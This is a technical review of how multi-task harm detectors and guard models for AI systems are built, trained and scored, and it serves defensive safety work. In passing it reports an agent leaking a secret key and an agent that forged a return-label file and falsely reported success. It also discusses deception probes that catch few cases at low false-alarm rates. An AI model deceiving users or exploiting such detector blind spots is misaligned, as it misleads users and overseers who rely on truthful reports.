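# Auxiliary Targets in Multi-Task Training of Detectors for Harmful Model Behaviour

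## What a harm detector predicts and what an auxiliary target is

A harm detector is a classifier that estimates whether any part of an exchange between a person and an AI model is harmful. Companies that run large language models use detectors to block a reply, halt an automated task or call in a human reviewer. Developers build a detector by labelling examples "harmful" or "harmless" and training the classifier until its output matches the labels. Many also add other labels to each example, such as whether the model refused, what kind of harm was at stake or what the user wanted, and train one classifier to predict them all. They do this partly because it is convenient and partly because they hope the extra labels will improve the prediction of harm. They can test this by training the same classifier with and without the extra labels and comparing the results.

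### Replies, actions and deceptive reports

A detector for a chatbot usually looks for harmful replies, such as working instructions for a weapon. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, and its actions can be harmful regardless of what it writes. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sends a secret key to an unauthorised outside service. The detector then has to judge a trajectory, the full record of request, actions and results. A trajectory can contain a risk even if the agent behaves safely, for example when the agent opens a web page that carries a malicious instruction and ignores it. *StepGuard* (2026) therefore uses separate labels for "a risk source is present" and "the agent behaved unsafely".

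Deception is harder still, because a deceptive report can look ordinary. In one task from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), agents had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent told the user. Another wrote a text file under the original filename, forwarded it, reported success and earned the higher task-completion score. Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive when it materially misleads the user about the task, the actions or the outcome. They judge this against the record of what happened and make no claim about intent. They divide deception into falsification (a false statement), concealment (leaving out a known problem) and equivocation (evasive wording about one). Of the 414 deceptive runs that received a type, 343 were falsification, 69 concealment and only 2 equivocation, so a detector would have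 almost no natural examples of equivocation to learn from.

### Guard models and probes

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) defines a guard model as a separate model that runs beside the monitored one and assesses its inputs or outputs without changing it. Most guard models are themselves language models that write out a verdict such as "unsafe". They are flexible, but running them costs money. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises running costs by about 25%.

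A probe avoids most of that computation because it reuses numbers the monitored model has already produced. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of these numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind averages them over the text, multiplies each average by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A short dangerous passage in a long text may barely change the averages, and in tests by Cunningham and colleagues the averaging probe did worse than even the smallest dedicated classifier. A variant that scores each word fragment separately and takes the highest value of a running average of the scores performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Google has put probes for cyber-attack requests into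 its Gemini products, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). Both groups studied probes that read only the user's request, so their probes predict something other than the harmfulness of a reply.

### One exchange, five labels

Suppose a user asks how to blow up a holiday photo to poster size without losing sharpness, and the model answers that it cannot help with explosives. A careful annotator would label the exchange like this:

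| Label | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Request harmfulness | Harmless | The user wants a larger print |
| Response harmfulness | Harmless | The reply gives nobody anything dangerous |
| Refusal | Yes | The model declined the whole request |
| Harm category | None | There is no harm to classify |
| User intent | Benign | Enlarging a photo |

A detector of response harmfulness is correct to output "harmless" here, but it doesn't catch the model's mistake. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation about questions on how to "kill" a computer process, and therefore labels refusal separately.

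If the request is instead how to blow up a neighbour's car and the model still refuses, the labels for request harmfulness, category and intent all change, while those for response harmfulness and refusal stay the same. If the model gives real instructions, those two labels change as well. If it goes along with the request but offers only a cartoon plot with no usable detail, the request is harmful, but the response is harmless and not a refusal. Each label therefore gives some information about the others but does not determine them.

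How closely the labels are related depends on the data. Rao and colleagues used a harm detector, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to detect refusals by counting every reply it labelled "safe" as a refusal. On harmful requests, this method scored 85.0 out of 100 on the F1 measure explained below. When harmless requests were included, it scored 64.1, because a safe reply to a harmless request is usually an answer rather than a refusal.

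Refusal also differs from request harmfulness because it describes how a particular model handled the request. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) gave the same prompts to fifteen models. For every pair of models, there were at least 115 prompts that one refused and the other did not. A refusal label collected from one model therefore partly reflects that model's training.

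The labels also differ in quality. Three annotators marked each item in the test set of Rao and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for request harmfulness and 0.50 for response harmfulness. Agreement was therefore lowest on response harmfulness, the label that matters most to a harm detector. Refusal is probably appealing as an additional label partly because people label it more consistently.

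### Main target, auxiliary target and baseline

The main target is the label one wants to predict better, usually the harmfulness of a reply or action. An auxiliary target is another label that the detector learns to predict, in the hope that this will improve its predictions of the main target. A multi-task detector is one model that learns to predict the main target and at least one auxiliary target together. The natural comparison is with a single-task detector, which is the same kind of model trained on the main target alone.

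Whether a label is the main target or an auxiliary one depends on what the detector is for. Refusal is an auxiliary target when the aim is to find harmful replies, but it is the main target when the aim is to check whether a model refuses to help harmless users.

An auxiliary target need not be available once the detector is in use. In *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, an early paper on the technique, Caruana and de Sa described a "Main Task" and "Extra Outputs", which they used only during training. They mention a pneumonia risk model that learned to predict laboratory results doctors would not yet have for a new patient. Similarly, a severity grade that a human reviewer assigns days after an incident could help train a detector that must decide within milliseconds.

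Some systems with several labels do not fit this scheme. *GLiGuard* (2026), a small guard model, computes its final verdict by applying fixed rules to several predictions, including the harm category and the jailbreak strategy (the trick a user employs to get around a model's safeguards). The extra labels therefore affect the verdict both directly and through training, so a gain could come from either. Its category and jailbreak annotations are also weak labels, meaning that an automatic process generated them instead of careful human annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of three types of deception and raised an alarm when any of them fired. Their probes are single-task detectors combined by a rule, with no shared learning between them.

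### Scoring a detector

A detector might score 1,000 replies, 100 of them harmful, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, it might flag 80 of the harmful replies and 40 of the 900 harmless ones.

Recall is the share of harmful replies that the detector flags, here 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 of 120, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 72.7 points out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that set off an alarm, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%.

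An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless replies must raise the threshold. Suppose 45 of the harmful replies still score above it.

| | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold for 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | 80 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 40 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| Recall | 80% | 45% |
| Precision | 67% | 83% |
| F1 | 72.7 | 58.4 |

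The 45% is the recall at a 1% false-positive rate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

For a detector in use, recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate matters most because harmful traffic is rare. If one reply in a thousand is harmful and the same detector screens a million replies at a threshold of 0.5, it catches 800 harmful replies and raises 44,400 false alarms. Precision drops below 2% and F1 falls from 72.7 to 3.5, although the detector is unchanged. F1 on a test set with many harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to the reviewers' workload.

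AUROC also misleads because it averages over thresholds that no operator would choose. The falsification probe of Zhang and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%) at a 1% false-positive rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 that detected none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms.

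For agents, it also matters whether the false-positive rate is per step or per run. If a detector checks every step and has a false-positive rate of p per step, a harmless run of n steps triggers at least one alarm with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the steps are independent. Gao calculates that this probability is 40% for ten steps at 5% per step. Zhang and colleagues set their 1% rate per turn, and the runs in *AgentDecept* averaged 16 turns, so under the same assumption about 15% of harmless runs would trigger a false alarm.

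Low false-positive rates also require large test sets. Gao's formula requires at least 59 independent harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% with 95% confidence, and at least 299 for a 1% limit. Cunningham and colleagues found recall at a single false-positive rate too noisy, so they averaged recall over rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, which gives the lower rates more weight.

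### From road images to guard models

The idea of training on extra labels is much older than language models. Caruana argued in *Multitask Learning* (1993) that collecting additional teaching signals may be more practical than writing an expert's knowledge into a learning system by hand. In one experiment from a longer paper, also cited as *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997), a small neural network learned to steer from simulated road images. A second network was trained on the same images, with the only change being added labels for eight other things to predict, such as the position of the road's edges. The second network's steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone.

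Content moderation systems began to predict several labels because platforms wanted to know what kind of abuse they were dealing with. According to *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), the early systems were classifiers trained on social-media posts. OpenAI's 2023 moderation classifier covered hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and harassment in one multi-task model. Llama Guard, from the same year, turned a general language model with 7 billion parameters into a guard model with six harm categories, and WildGuard added a refusal label in 2024. These systems have since been superseded, although WildGuard is still used as a baseline and its dataset is still used for training. The guard models of 2026 predict far more. Opir has a taxonomy of 996 categories, and *StepGuard* outputs a verdict, the presence and type of a risk source and, optionally, the step at which an agent went wrong.

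### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Testing whether an auxiliary target improves detection of the main one requires a single-task detector that matches the multi-task one in everything but the extra label. Abu Nada, Latif and Qadir (2023) came close to this comparison in *Lightweight Toxicity Detection in Spoken Language*. Their main target was whether a speech clip is toxic, and their auxiliary target was its transcript. Adding the transcript in training raised F1 from 86.5 to 90.3. In use, the model outputs only the toxicity verdict, so the whole gain must have come through training. However, the multi-task version had an additional setting, the weight of the transcript, which they tuned by search, and AUROC rose by only about one point.

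Whether one model can replace several is a question of cost and convenience, and a multi-task detector can do so even if it is slightly worse at every job than a specialist. Caruana said explicitly that the purpose of training on many tasks was not to reduce the number of models, and advised letting performance on the extra tasks degrade if the main one gained. A multi-task product may also reveal little about the benefit of its labels, and Opir is an example. Its large English multi-task model averages 80.5 points of F1 over twelve safety tests, against 62.4 for the English model that predicts only safe or unsafe. In the multilingual pair, the binary model scores higher, with 72.0 against 68.6 for the multi-task model. Neither gap can be attributed to the labels, because within each pair the underlying network differs and the multi-task model trained on about twice as many examples.

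An auxiliary target might help a detector on unfamiliar examples but not on familiar ones, or the reverse. Opir's large model, which was trained on part of WildGuard's data, scores 97.9 on WildGuard's request test but 57.3 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. All eleven systems in that comparison score between 49 and 63 on ToxicChat, so the drop isn't evidence against multi-task training in particular, but it shows that a test resembling the training data can greatly overstate how well a detector handles new data. Measuring an auxiliary target's effect on new data requires comparing the same matched pair of detectors again on an out-of-distribution test, which uses data of a kind neither detector was trained on.

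## How one model is built to predict several targets

A harm detector with an auxiliary target needs a single model to make at least two predictions. Guard models do this in three main ways. Some add a small output layer for each target on top of a shared network, some generate their answers as text, and some take the list of questions as part of the input. The choice determines which parameters the targets share, and therefore how an auxiliary target can affect the main one.

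### A shared encoder with one head per target

An encoder is a network that converts a text into a list of numbers, its representation. In this design all targets use the same encoder, and each has its own head, a small layer that turns the representation into a prediction. LionGuard 2, a content filter in use across the Singapore government, is a compact example. As Tan, Chua and colleagues explain in *LionGuard 2* (2025), it processes a text in three steps:

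1. An embedding model from OpenAI converts the text into 3,072 numbers. Training leaves this model unchanged.
2. Two layers that all targets share transform those numbers.
3. Seven heads take the result as input. Six estimate how likely the text is to belong to a harm category, such as violence or self-harm, and the seventh estimates how likely it is to be unsafe at all.

The heads do not pass their outputs to one another, so an error in the violence head does not change the safe/unsafe prediction. The violence labels can affect that prediction only during training, by changing the shared layers in step 2.

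Training on one target can improve the representation used for the others only if the targets share trainable layers. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which covers guard models for text and images, describes a category head and three heads that imitate the verdicts of other guard models. All four use a frozen representation, so fitting the category head cannot help the other heads this way. If a developer freezes the encoder and gives each target a fully separate head, the result is a set of single-task detectors that run together.

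A detector's heads can still share trainable layers when most of the network is frozen. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector from Alibaba that takes activations from the monitored model and never changes that model's parameters. Trainable layers combine activations from several depths of the model and feed the result to all nine heads. Extra heads also take very little computation to run. The developers merged the weights of the nine heads so that running them takes two matrix multiplications instead of eighteen.

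### A language model that writes its answers in sequence

Most large guard models write their predictions as text instead of using a separate head for each target. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one such model, Qwen3Guard-Gen, from Alibaba's Qwen team. It takes a long instruction containing the task, the safety policy, the list of harm categories and the conversation. It then writes a few lines giving a safety label, a category and, if it is judging a reply, whether the reply is a refusal. WildGuard also writes out its answers on request harm, refusal and response harm.

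A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and the probabilities for each token depend on everything before it. For a text x, the probability of a full set of answers is therefore a product:

p(verdict, category, refusal | x) = p(verdict | x) × p(category | x, verdict) × p(refusal | x, verdict, category)

The model can use its earlier answers when it writes later ones, so a developer who wants the category to inform the verdict has to put the category first. A wrong category can then lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose the model names the right category 80% of the time, and its verdict is right in 95% of those cases but in only 60% of the others. The verdict is then right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of the time. Ordinary training can hide this problem because it supplies the correct earlier answers, whereas in use the model has only its own.

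All targets share all parameters here, including the output layer, but they may not count equally in training. The usual training procedure penalises errors on every token, so a five-token category name contributes five terms to the loss, while a "yes" contributes one.

Writing out labels also takes time. *GLiGuard* reports timings for 64-token inputs on one graphics processor. Qwen3Guard took 426 milliseconds with 8 billion parameters and 421 with 4 billion. Google's ShieldGemma took 85 milliseconds despite having 27 billion parameters, because it writes a single "yes" or "no". In this comparison, the length of the answer affected the time more than the size of the model did, so each additional written label adds a meaningful delay.

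For live monitoring, the Qwen team built a second version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which uses heads instead of written answers and scores each token of a reply as it appears. Its F1 is about two points lower on average, but the difference can't be attributed to the heads alone, because this version also has to judge a reply before it is complete.

### An encoder that receives the tasks and labels as input

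GLiGuard, which the company Fastino released in May 2026, combines features of both designs. It has about 0.3 billion parameters and gives all its answers in one pass, without generating text. A developer can ask it whether a request is safe, whether a reply is safe, whether the reply is a refusal, and which of 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies are present.

Suppose a developer wants a safety verdict and a harm category for a request. The program first builds a single input. It starts with a marker for a new task, the task's name ("prompt safety classification"), and the labels "safe" and "unsafe", each preceded by a label marker. Another task marker follows, with the name of the category task and its labels, such as "violence & weapons" and "privacy violation". The request comes after a separator.

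An encoder then processes the whole sequence at once, and every position can draw on those before and after it. The encoder's output at each label marker is a vector that reflects the label, the other labels and the request. The vector for "violence & weapons" therefore differs from one request to the next.

A small two-layer network converts each of these vectors into a single score. GLiGuard uses this same network for every label of every task, whether the label is "unsafe", "refusal" or "privacy violation", so no target has its own head.

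The last step turns scores into probabilities. For a task with exactly one right answer, the probabilities have to add up to 1. If "safe" scores 0.2 and "unsafe" scores 1.4, the probability of "unsafe" is e^1.4 / (e^0.2 + e^1.4), or 0.77. For the category task, where several labels may apply, the program converts each score s separately with the function 1 / (1 + e^−s). A score of 0.9 for violence gives 0.71, and a score of −2 for privacy gives 0.12. The program reports every category with a probability of at least 0.5. If none reaches 0.5, it reports the most probable one.

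Unlike separate heads, this design lets information pass between targets. The label vectors depend on one another, so adding the category task to the input can change the safety score even though the weights stay the same. To help the model handle different lists of tasks, the developers shuffled the labels during training, dropped each label with a probability of 15% and dropped whole tasks with a probability of 5%. The paper claims flexibility only in combining the supported tasks, and the model may not recognise a new category typed into the input.

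### The joint loss and missing labels

In all three designs, training adjusts the parameters to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. For one label the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. It is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. With several targets, the developer adds up the losses:

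L = Σₖ λₖ mₖ ℓₖ

Here ℓₖ is the loss on target k and λₖ is the weight the developer gives that target. The mask mₖ is 1 if the example has a label for target k and 0 otherwise. Developers need the mask because they combine datasets that have different labels, and some datasets contain requests without replies.

A detector might have response harmfulness as its main target, with a weight of 1, and request harmfulness and refusal as auxiliary targets, each with a weight of 0.5. In example A, a user asks how to read a partner's private messages and the model explains how. All three labels are present. Example B is a harmless request with no reply, so only request harmfulness has a label.

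| Target | Weight | A: probability of correct label | A: weighted loss | B: probability of correct label | B: weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response harmfulness | 1 | 0.60 | 0.511 | no label | 0 |
| Request harmfulness | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.053 | 0.70 | 0.178 |
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.081 | no label | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.645 | | 0.178 |

Example B has a request but no reply, so it adds nothing to the response loss and doesn't train the response head directly. Its request loss still changes the shared encoder, which the response head depends on, so training on it can make the detector better or worse at recognising harmful replies.

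*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a paper on the safety of systems that generate audio and video, counts the response loss only when a real reply and an applicable label exist. Without this mask, the developer would have to invent a label for each missing reply. Labelling them all "harmless" would push the response predictions towards "harmless" on examples that contain no evidence either way.

How a developer averages the loss also affects the balance between targets. The response loss above is 0.511 / 2, or about 0.255, when averaged over both examples, and 0.511 when averaged only over the examples that have a response label. In a large dataset where one example in ten has a reply, the first method cuts the effective weight of the main target to a tenth of its nominal value. *PGuard* averages over the labels available for each piece of text, so a label gets full weight if it is the only one and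 a third of the weight if there are three. Adding auxiliary labels to an example therefore dilutes its main label.

Many developers leave the weights equal. Tan and colleagues and *Multi2AV-Safety* both do this, and *GLiGuard* sums the task losses unweighted, with an extra term that discourages overconfident predictions. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) gives each term its own weight, but its terms are different kinds of loss, such as classification and hidden-word prediction, rather than losses on different labels.

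Giving each task's loss the same weight doesn't give the tasks equal influence on training. GLiGuard's safety task has one loss term per example, but its category task adds up a separate yes/no loss for each label. In an untrained model whose probabilities are all near one half, the safety loss is about ln 2, or 0.69, while the losses for 14 category labels add up to about 9.7. The auxiliary category task therefore makes up most of the total loss at the start. The gap narrows as the model learns that most categories are absent from most texts. Some methods adjust the weights during training.

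Harmless examples have no harm category, so developers must decide how to handle them when training the category task. Qwen3Guard-Stream masks the category loss whenever the correct safety label is "safe". Its category heads therefore never train on harmless text, and their output on such text means little. GLiGuard adds a "benign" label to its category and strategy tasks and trains them on harmless examples too. A developer can therefore use those tasks as additional ways to flag harmful text, which would not make sense with Qwen3Guard-Stream's category heads.

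The benign labels, however, add little new information. GLiGuard was trained on WildGuardTrain, WildGuard's training set, which already had labels for request safety, response safety and refusal. The developers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each unsafe text with its safety label and asked for one of the 14 harm categories. For each unsafe request, they also asked for one of the 11 jailbreak strategies. They labelled safe texts "benign" automatically, without querying GPT-4.1.

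For requests, the distinction between "benign" and the jailbreak strategies therefore repeats the original safety label. Only the particular strategy is new information, and the same is largely true of the categories. Every harmful request had to receive a strategy, even if it was bluntly worded. The category task allows several answers, but GPT-4.1 chose only one, so a text that contains both threats and private data is treated in training as if it lacked one of them.

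### Using auxiliary predictions in the verdict

A developer can discard the auxiliary predictions after training, as Caruana and de Sa intended for their extra outputs. Many guard models use them in the verdict instead. GLiGuard does so with override rules:

- A request counts as unsafe if the safety prediction is "unsafe" or if the model predicts any category other than "benign".
- An optional extension also counts a request as unsafe if the model predicts any jailbreak strategy.
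- A reply counts as safe if the model predicts that it is a refusal.

The developers tested the rules for requests with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to measure what it contributes. They report F1 scores on five public test sets.

| A request is unsafe if the model predicts | OpenAI | Aegis 2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
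| "Unsafe" | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| "Unsafe" or a harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| "Unsafe" or a jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

All four rows use the same jointly trained weights. The detector in the top row, which scores 87.0, also learned categories and strategies in training, but its verdict does not use those predictions. The gain of 0.7 points therefore measures the effect of the rule, not the effect of joint training. Measuring the latter would require a second GLiGuard trained on the safety labels alone.

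The 0.7-point gain is weak evidence even for the rule itself. The gain comes from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. SimpleSafetyTests contains only unsafe requests, as Tan and colleagues point out, so a rule that adds alarms cannot cause a false alarm there. On the other three sets, the average falls from 82.0 to 80.6 with the category override and to 79.6 with both. The developers also chose the category override because it had the best average on these same tests, so the reported gain is somewhat optimistic.

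The OpenAI set shows the largest loss, 4.0 points with the category override and 6.1 with both. Part of this loss is probably due to a difference in policy. The Qwen team found that borderline content is labelled more permissively in this set than in others. The team's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Gen scores 68.8 on it when borderline requests count as unsafe and 81.3 when they count as safe. An override can only make verdicts stricter, so it makes such a mismatch worse.

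Some of the errors in GLiGuard's error analysis are clearly the model's fault. The model labelled the question "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content. In other cases the test label looks wrong, such as a request for a hit man that the benchmark counts as safe. The fallback in the category task may add more false alarms. If "benign" has a probability of 0.42 and "violence" has 0.45, the program reports violence, and the override then changes a safe verdict to unsafe based on a prediction below 50%.

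For responses, the category override did not change average F1, which was 82.7 with and without it. F1 rose by 2.1 points on HarmBench but fell by 0.4 on SafeRLHF, 0.9 on BeaverTails and 0.7 on XSTest. This result is the more relevant one because response harmfulness is usually the main target, and it gives no reason to prefer the override.

The refusal rule changes "unsafe" to "safe", so it can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. The developers write that their overrides add to recall without reducing it, but that is true only of the category and strategy rules. The response ablation does not cover the refusal rule. If a reply opens with a refusal and then gives the dangerous details anyway, GLiGuard may label it a refusal, and the rule would then mark it safe. *UniGuard* (2026) includes this pattern in its instructions for generating risky conversations.

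### What an extra alarm costs

The category override raises an alarm if either the main prediction or a second signal does. Its effect on precision depends heavily on how rare harmful messages are. Suppose that, of 10,000 messages, 100 (1%) are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. The main detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it catches 90 harmful messages and raises 495 false alarms. Its precision is 90 / 585, or 15.4%.

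If a second signal catches 30% of the harmful messages the detector missed and fires on 2% of the harmless messages the detector let through, it catches 3 of the 10 misses and adds about 188 false alarms. Recall rises to 93%, and precision falls to 93 / 776, or about 12.0%. The second signal adds about 63 false alarms for each additional catch, compared with 5.5 per catch for the main detector. To leave precision unchanged, it could add no more than 16 or 17 false alarms, so it would have to fire on less than 0.2% of the remaining harmless messages.

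On a test set that is half harmful, the same two detectors give the opposite impression:

| | Recall | Precision at 1% harmful | F1 at 1% harmful | Precision at 50% harmful | F1 at 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector alone | 90% | 15.4% | 26.3 | 94.7% | 92.3 |
| Either one fires | 93% | 12.0% | 21.2 | 93.1% | 93.0 |

The rule gains 0.7 points of F1 on the balanced set and loses 5 points on the realistic traffic. GLiGuard's average gain on requests is the same size and was also measured on tests with a high share of harmful examples. A model with a small gain on such tests could still perform substantially worse in use.

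The assumed false-positive rate of 5% is realistic for requests. Six versions of the detector in *PGuard* flagged between 3.7% and 5.1% of requests on average across two collections of ordinary traffic. The rate was below 0.6% for Alpaca, a set of simple instructions, but between 7.0% and 9.6% for WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot.

Some auxiliary signals flag far more than 2% of the harmless cases that matter. Request harmfulness would do so if used as a second alarm for harmful replies, because well-trained models usually refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers 41,944 exchanges with seven models and uses another language model to judge the replies. That model judged at least 93% of the replies to requests labelled malicious to be safe.

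*PGuard* uses 29 harm categories and raises an alarm if any of them exceeds its threshold. False alarms add up across categories, as they do across an agent's steps. If each category had a false-alarm rate of only 0.2% and errors were independent, the combined rate would be 5.6%. The developers therefore set a separate threshold for each category using held-out data. In one version, the thresholds for text replies range from 10% to 99%. GLiGuard, by contrast, uses a threshold of 50% for every task and test.

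Because the predictions have separate thresholds, an override can be tested more fairly by comparing it with a lower threshold on the main prediction. Lowering that threshold also increases both recall and false alarms, but it needs no auxiliary target. The auxiliary signal is useful in the verdict only if it catches more harmful messages than the lower threshold does at the same false-positive rate. GLiGuard's ablation doesn't include this comparison.

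Requiring both signals to fire instead reduces false alarms. *PGuard* describes a cascade in which its detector screens everything and a separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard, reviews only what the detector flags. Adding the second model cut the share of blocked replies on ordinary Alpaca traffic from 0.215% to 0.056%. On a set of jailbreak attempts, precision on replies rose from 95% to 100% while recall stayed at 86.4%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 22 harmful replies in which the second model removed one false alarm, so the Alpaca result is the stronger evidence. A cascade cannot have higher recall than its first detector, because the second model never receives the messages that the first let through.

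## Why an auxiliary target can help or harm the main one

Training a harm detector to predict refusal as well as harm changes the parameters that both targets share, which can improve or worsen its detection of harm. The effect depends on what the two targets have in common, how many labels each has and how the developer balances their losses.

### How an extra label can improve shared features

A feature is anything a network computes from a text on the way to its predictions, such as a number that rises when a reply gives step-by-step instructions. Caruana described four ways a second target can improve the features the first one needs, and confirmed each on small artificial problems.

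The simplest way an auxiliary target can help is data amplification. Harm and refusal both depend on whether a reply supplies what the user asked for. Annotators make mistakes on both labels, and if those mistakes are independent, the network can average them out and learn this shared feature as if it had more data. Correlated mistakes weaken the effect. Averaging two equally noisy labels whose errors have correlation r multiplies the noise variance by (1 + r)/2, so the variance halves when the errors are independent but falls by only 10% when r is 0.8. A developer who asks one language model for both labels at once should probably expect correlated errors.

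A clearer training signal also helps a network learn which parts of its input matter, an effect Caruana calls attribute selection. If the harmful replies in a small training set happen to be long, a detector may treat length as evidence of harm. Harm-category labels counteract this because the detector can tell weapons advice from fraud by subject matter but not by length.

The third mechanism, which Caruana calls eavesdropping, applies when a feature is easy to learn from one target and hard to learn from another. Whether a reply declines a request almost determines the refusal label, so a network trained on refusals learns that feature quickly. The same feature helps predict harm only in combination with others, so a network trained on harm labels alone may never learn it. Joint training puts the feature in the shared layers, where the harm head can use it. In the extreme case, the developer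 makes the needed feature itself an auxiliary target, for example by labelling whether a reply contains usable instructions.

The fourth mechanism, representation bias, applies when a network can fit its labels in more than one way. A harm detector might fit its training set by recognising dangerous topics or by recognising usable instructions. If a severity label depends only on usable instructions, adding it steers the network towards recognising them. Caruana tested this with two tasks that shared one solution, A. Networks trained only on the first task were equally likely to reach A or B, and those trained only on the second were equally likely to reach A or C. Networks trained on both usually reached A. In another version, the first task always led to B. When the tasks were trained together, the second usually led to C, although it was equally likely to lead to A when trained alone.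 An auxiliary target can therefore also push the main one away from a good solution.

To check that the gains on more realistic problems came from the extra labels' content, Caruana shuffled those labels among the training examples. This kept each label's frequency but broke its link to the input. Performance fell back to roughly the single-task level.

Caruana's networks started from random weights, whereas a guard model usually starts from a language model that has probably already learned to represent refusals and dangerous topics. Attribute selection and eavesdropping may therefore help less. Representation bias may still matter, because fine-tuning determines which existing features the model uses.

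Joint training can also help some tasks more than others. In one experiment, a robot predicted its sensor readings after moving forward. Training on four distances together cut the error at eight metres by 10.9% but raised it at one metre by 2.7%, though the increase was not statistically significant. Caruana conjectured that harder tasks have more to gain. If so, this would favour harm detection, because its main target is usually harder to label consistently than refusal.

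The pneumonia model showed a similar pattern across thresholds. Adding an output trained to predict the same outcome with a different error measure cut mistakes by 10.8% when the model picked out the safest tenth of patients. When it picked out the safest half, mistakes rose by 1.9%, which was not statistically significant. An auxiliary target might likewise help a harm detector at a 1% false-positive rate and do nothing at 10%, or the reverse.

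### What learning bounds guarantee

Data amplification has a mathematical counterpart. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, studied networks in which T targets share an encoder with W parameters, and each target has a small head that reads k features from it. For a fixed accuracy, and leaving out constants, the number of examples sufficient for each target is about

k + W/T.

With k = 100 and W = 100,000, a single target needs about 100,100 examples, while five targets need about 20,100 each. The examples needed to learn the shared encoder are divided among the five targets, but each target still needs about 100 examples to learn its own head.

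The saving for harm detection is smaller than it looks, because the theorem assumes a separate sample for each target, and the five targets together still need 100,500 examples. Developers of guard models often put several labels on the same texts. Baxter also considers this case, and the number of distinct texts is then about Tk + W, again 100,500. The bound therefore supports borrowing texts from other labelled datasets, but it doesn't imply that adding labels to the same texts will reduce the number of texts needed. It is only an upper limit, however, and Caruana's steering network did improve when the same images received more labels.

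The guarantee also applies to the average error over all targets. Suppose five separate detectors each have an error of 10%. If joint training lowers four of the errors to 8% and raises the fifth to 13%, the average improves to 9%, but a developer whose main target is the fifth ends up with a worse detector.

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, refined this kind of result. They compared the average error with the lowest that any encoder and heads of the chosen type could achieve. With n examples for each of T targets, the excess typically has three parts:

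- The cost of learning the encoder, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nT).
- The cost of learning the heads, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however many targets there are.
- A small allowance for an unlucky sample.

The result holds even if no encoder suits all the targets, but then the lowest achievable error is high. The authors hope this error is low but do not assume it.

Maurer and colleagues also worked out when joint training is safely better than separate training for simple linear classifiers. If the input has d dimensions and K shared features are enough for every target, n should be far above K and far below d, and T should be far above K²d. LionGuard 2's inputs have 3,072 dimensions, so with ten shared features it would need far more than 300,000 targets to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so joint training may well help with fewer targets,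 but the theory does not guarantee a gain for a detector with five labels. They add that joint training isn't worth the extra computation if the data already have only about K dimensions.

### How good an auxiliary target has to be

The value of an imperfect auxiliary target depends on the number of main labels, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the average harm rating of replies about household chemicals. The developer has n ratings of replies and m ratings of requests on the same subject, all with noise of variance s². The true average for requests is higher by d because raters judge them more harshly.

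The average of the reply ratings has an expected squared error of s²/n. If the developer pools all n + m ratings and takes a simple average, the noise falls but the request ratings pull the estimate off by md/(n + m). The expected squared error becomes

(md/(n + m))² + s²/(n + m).

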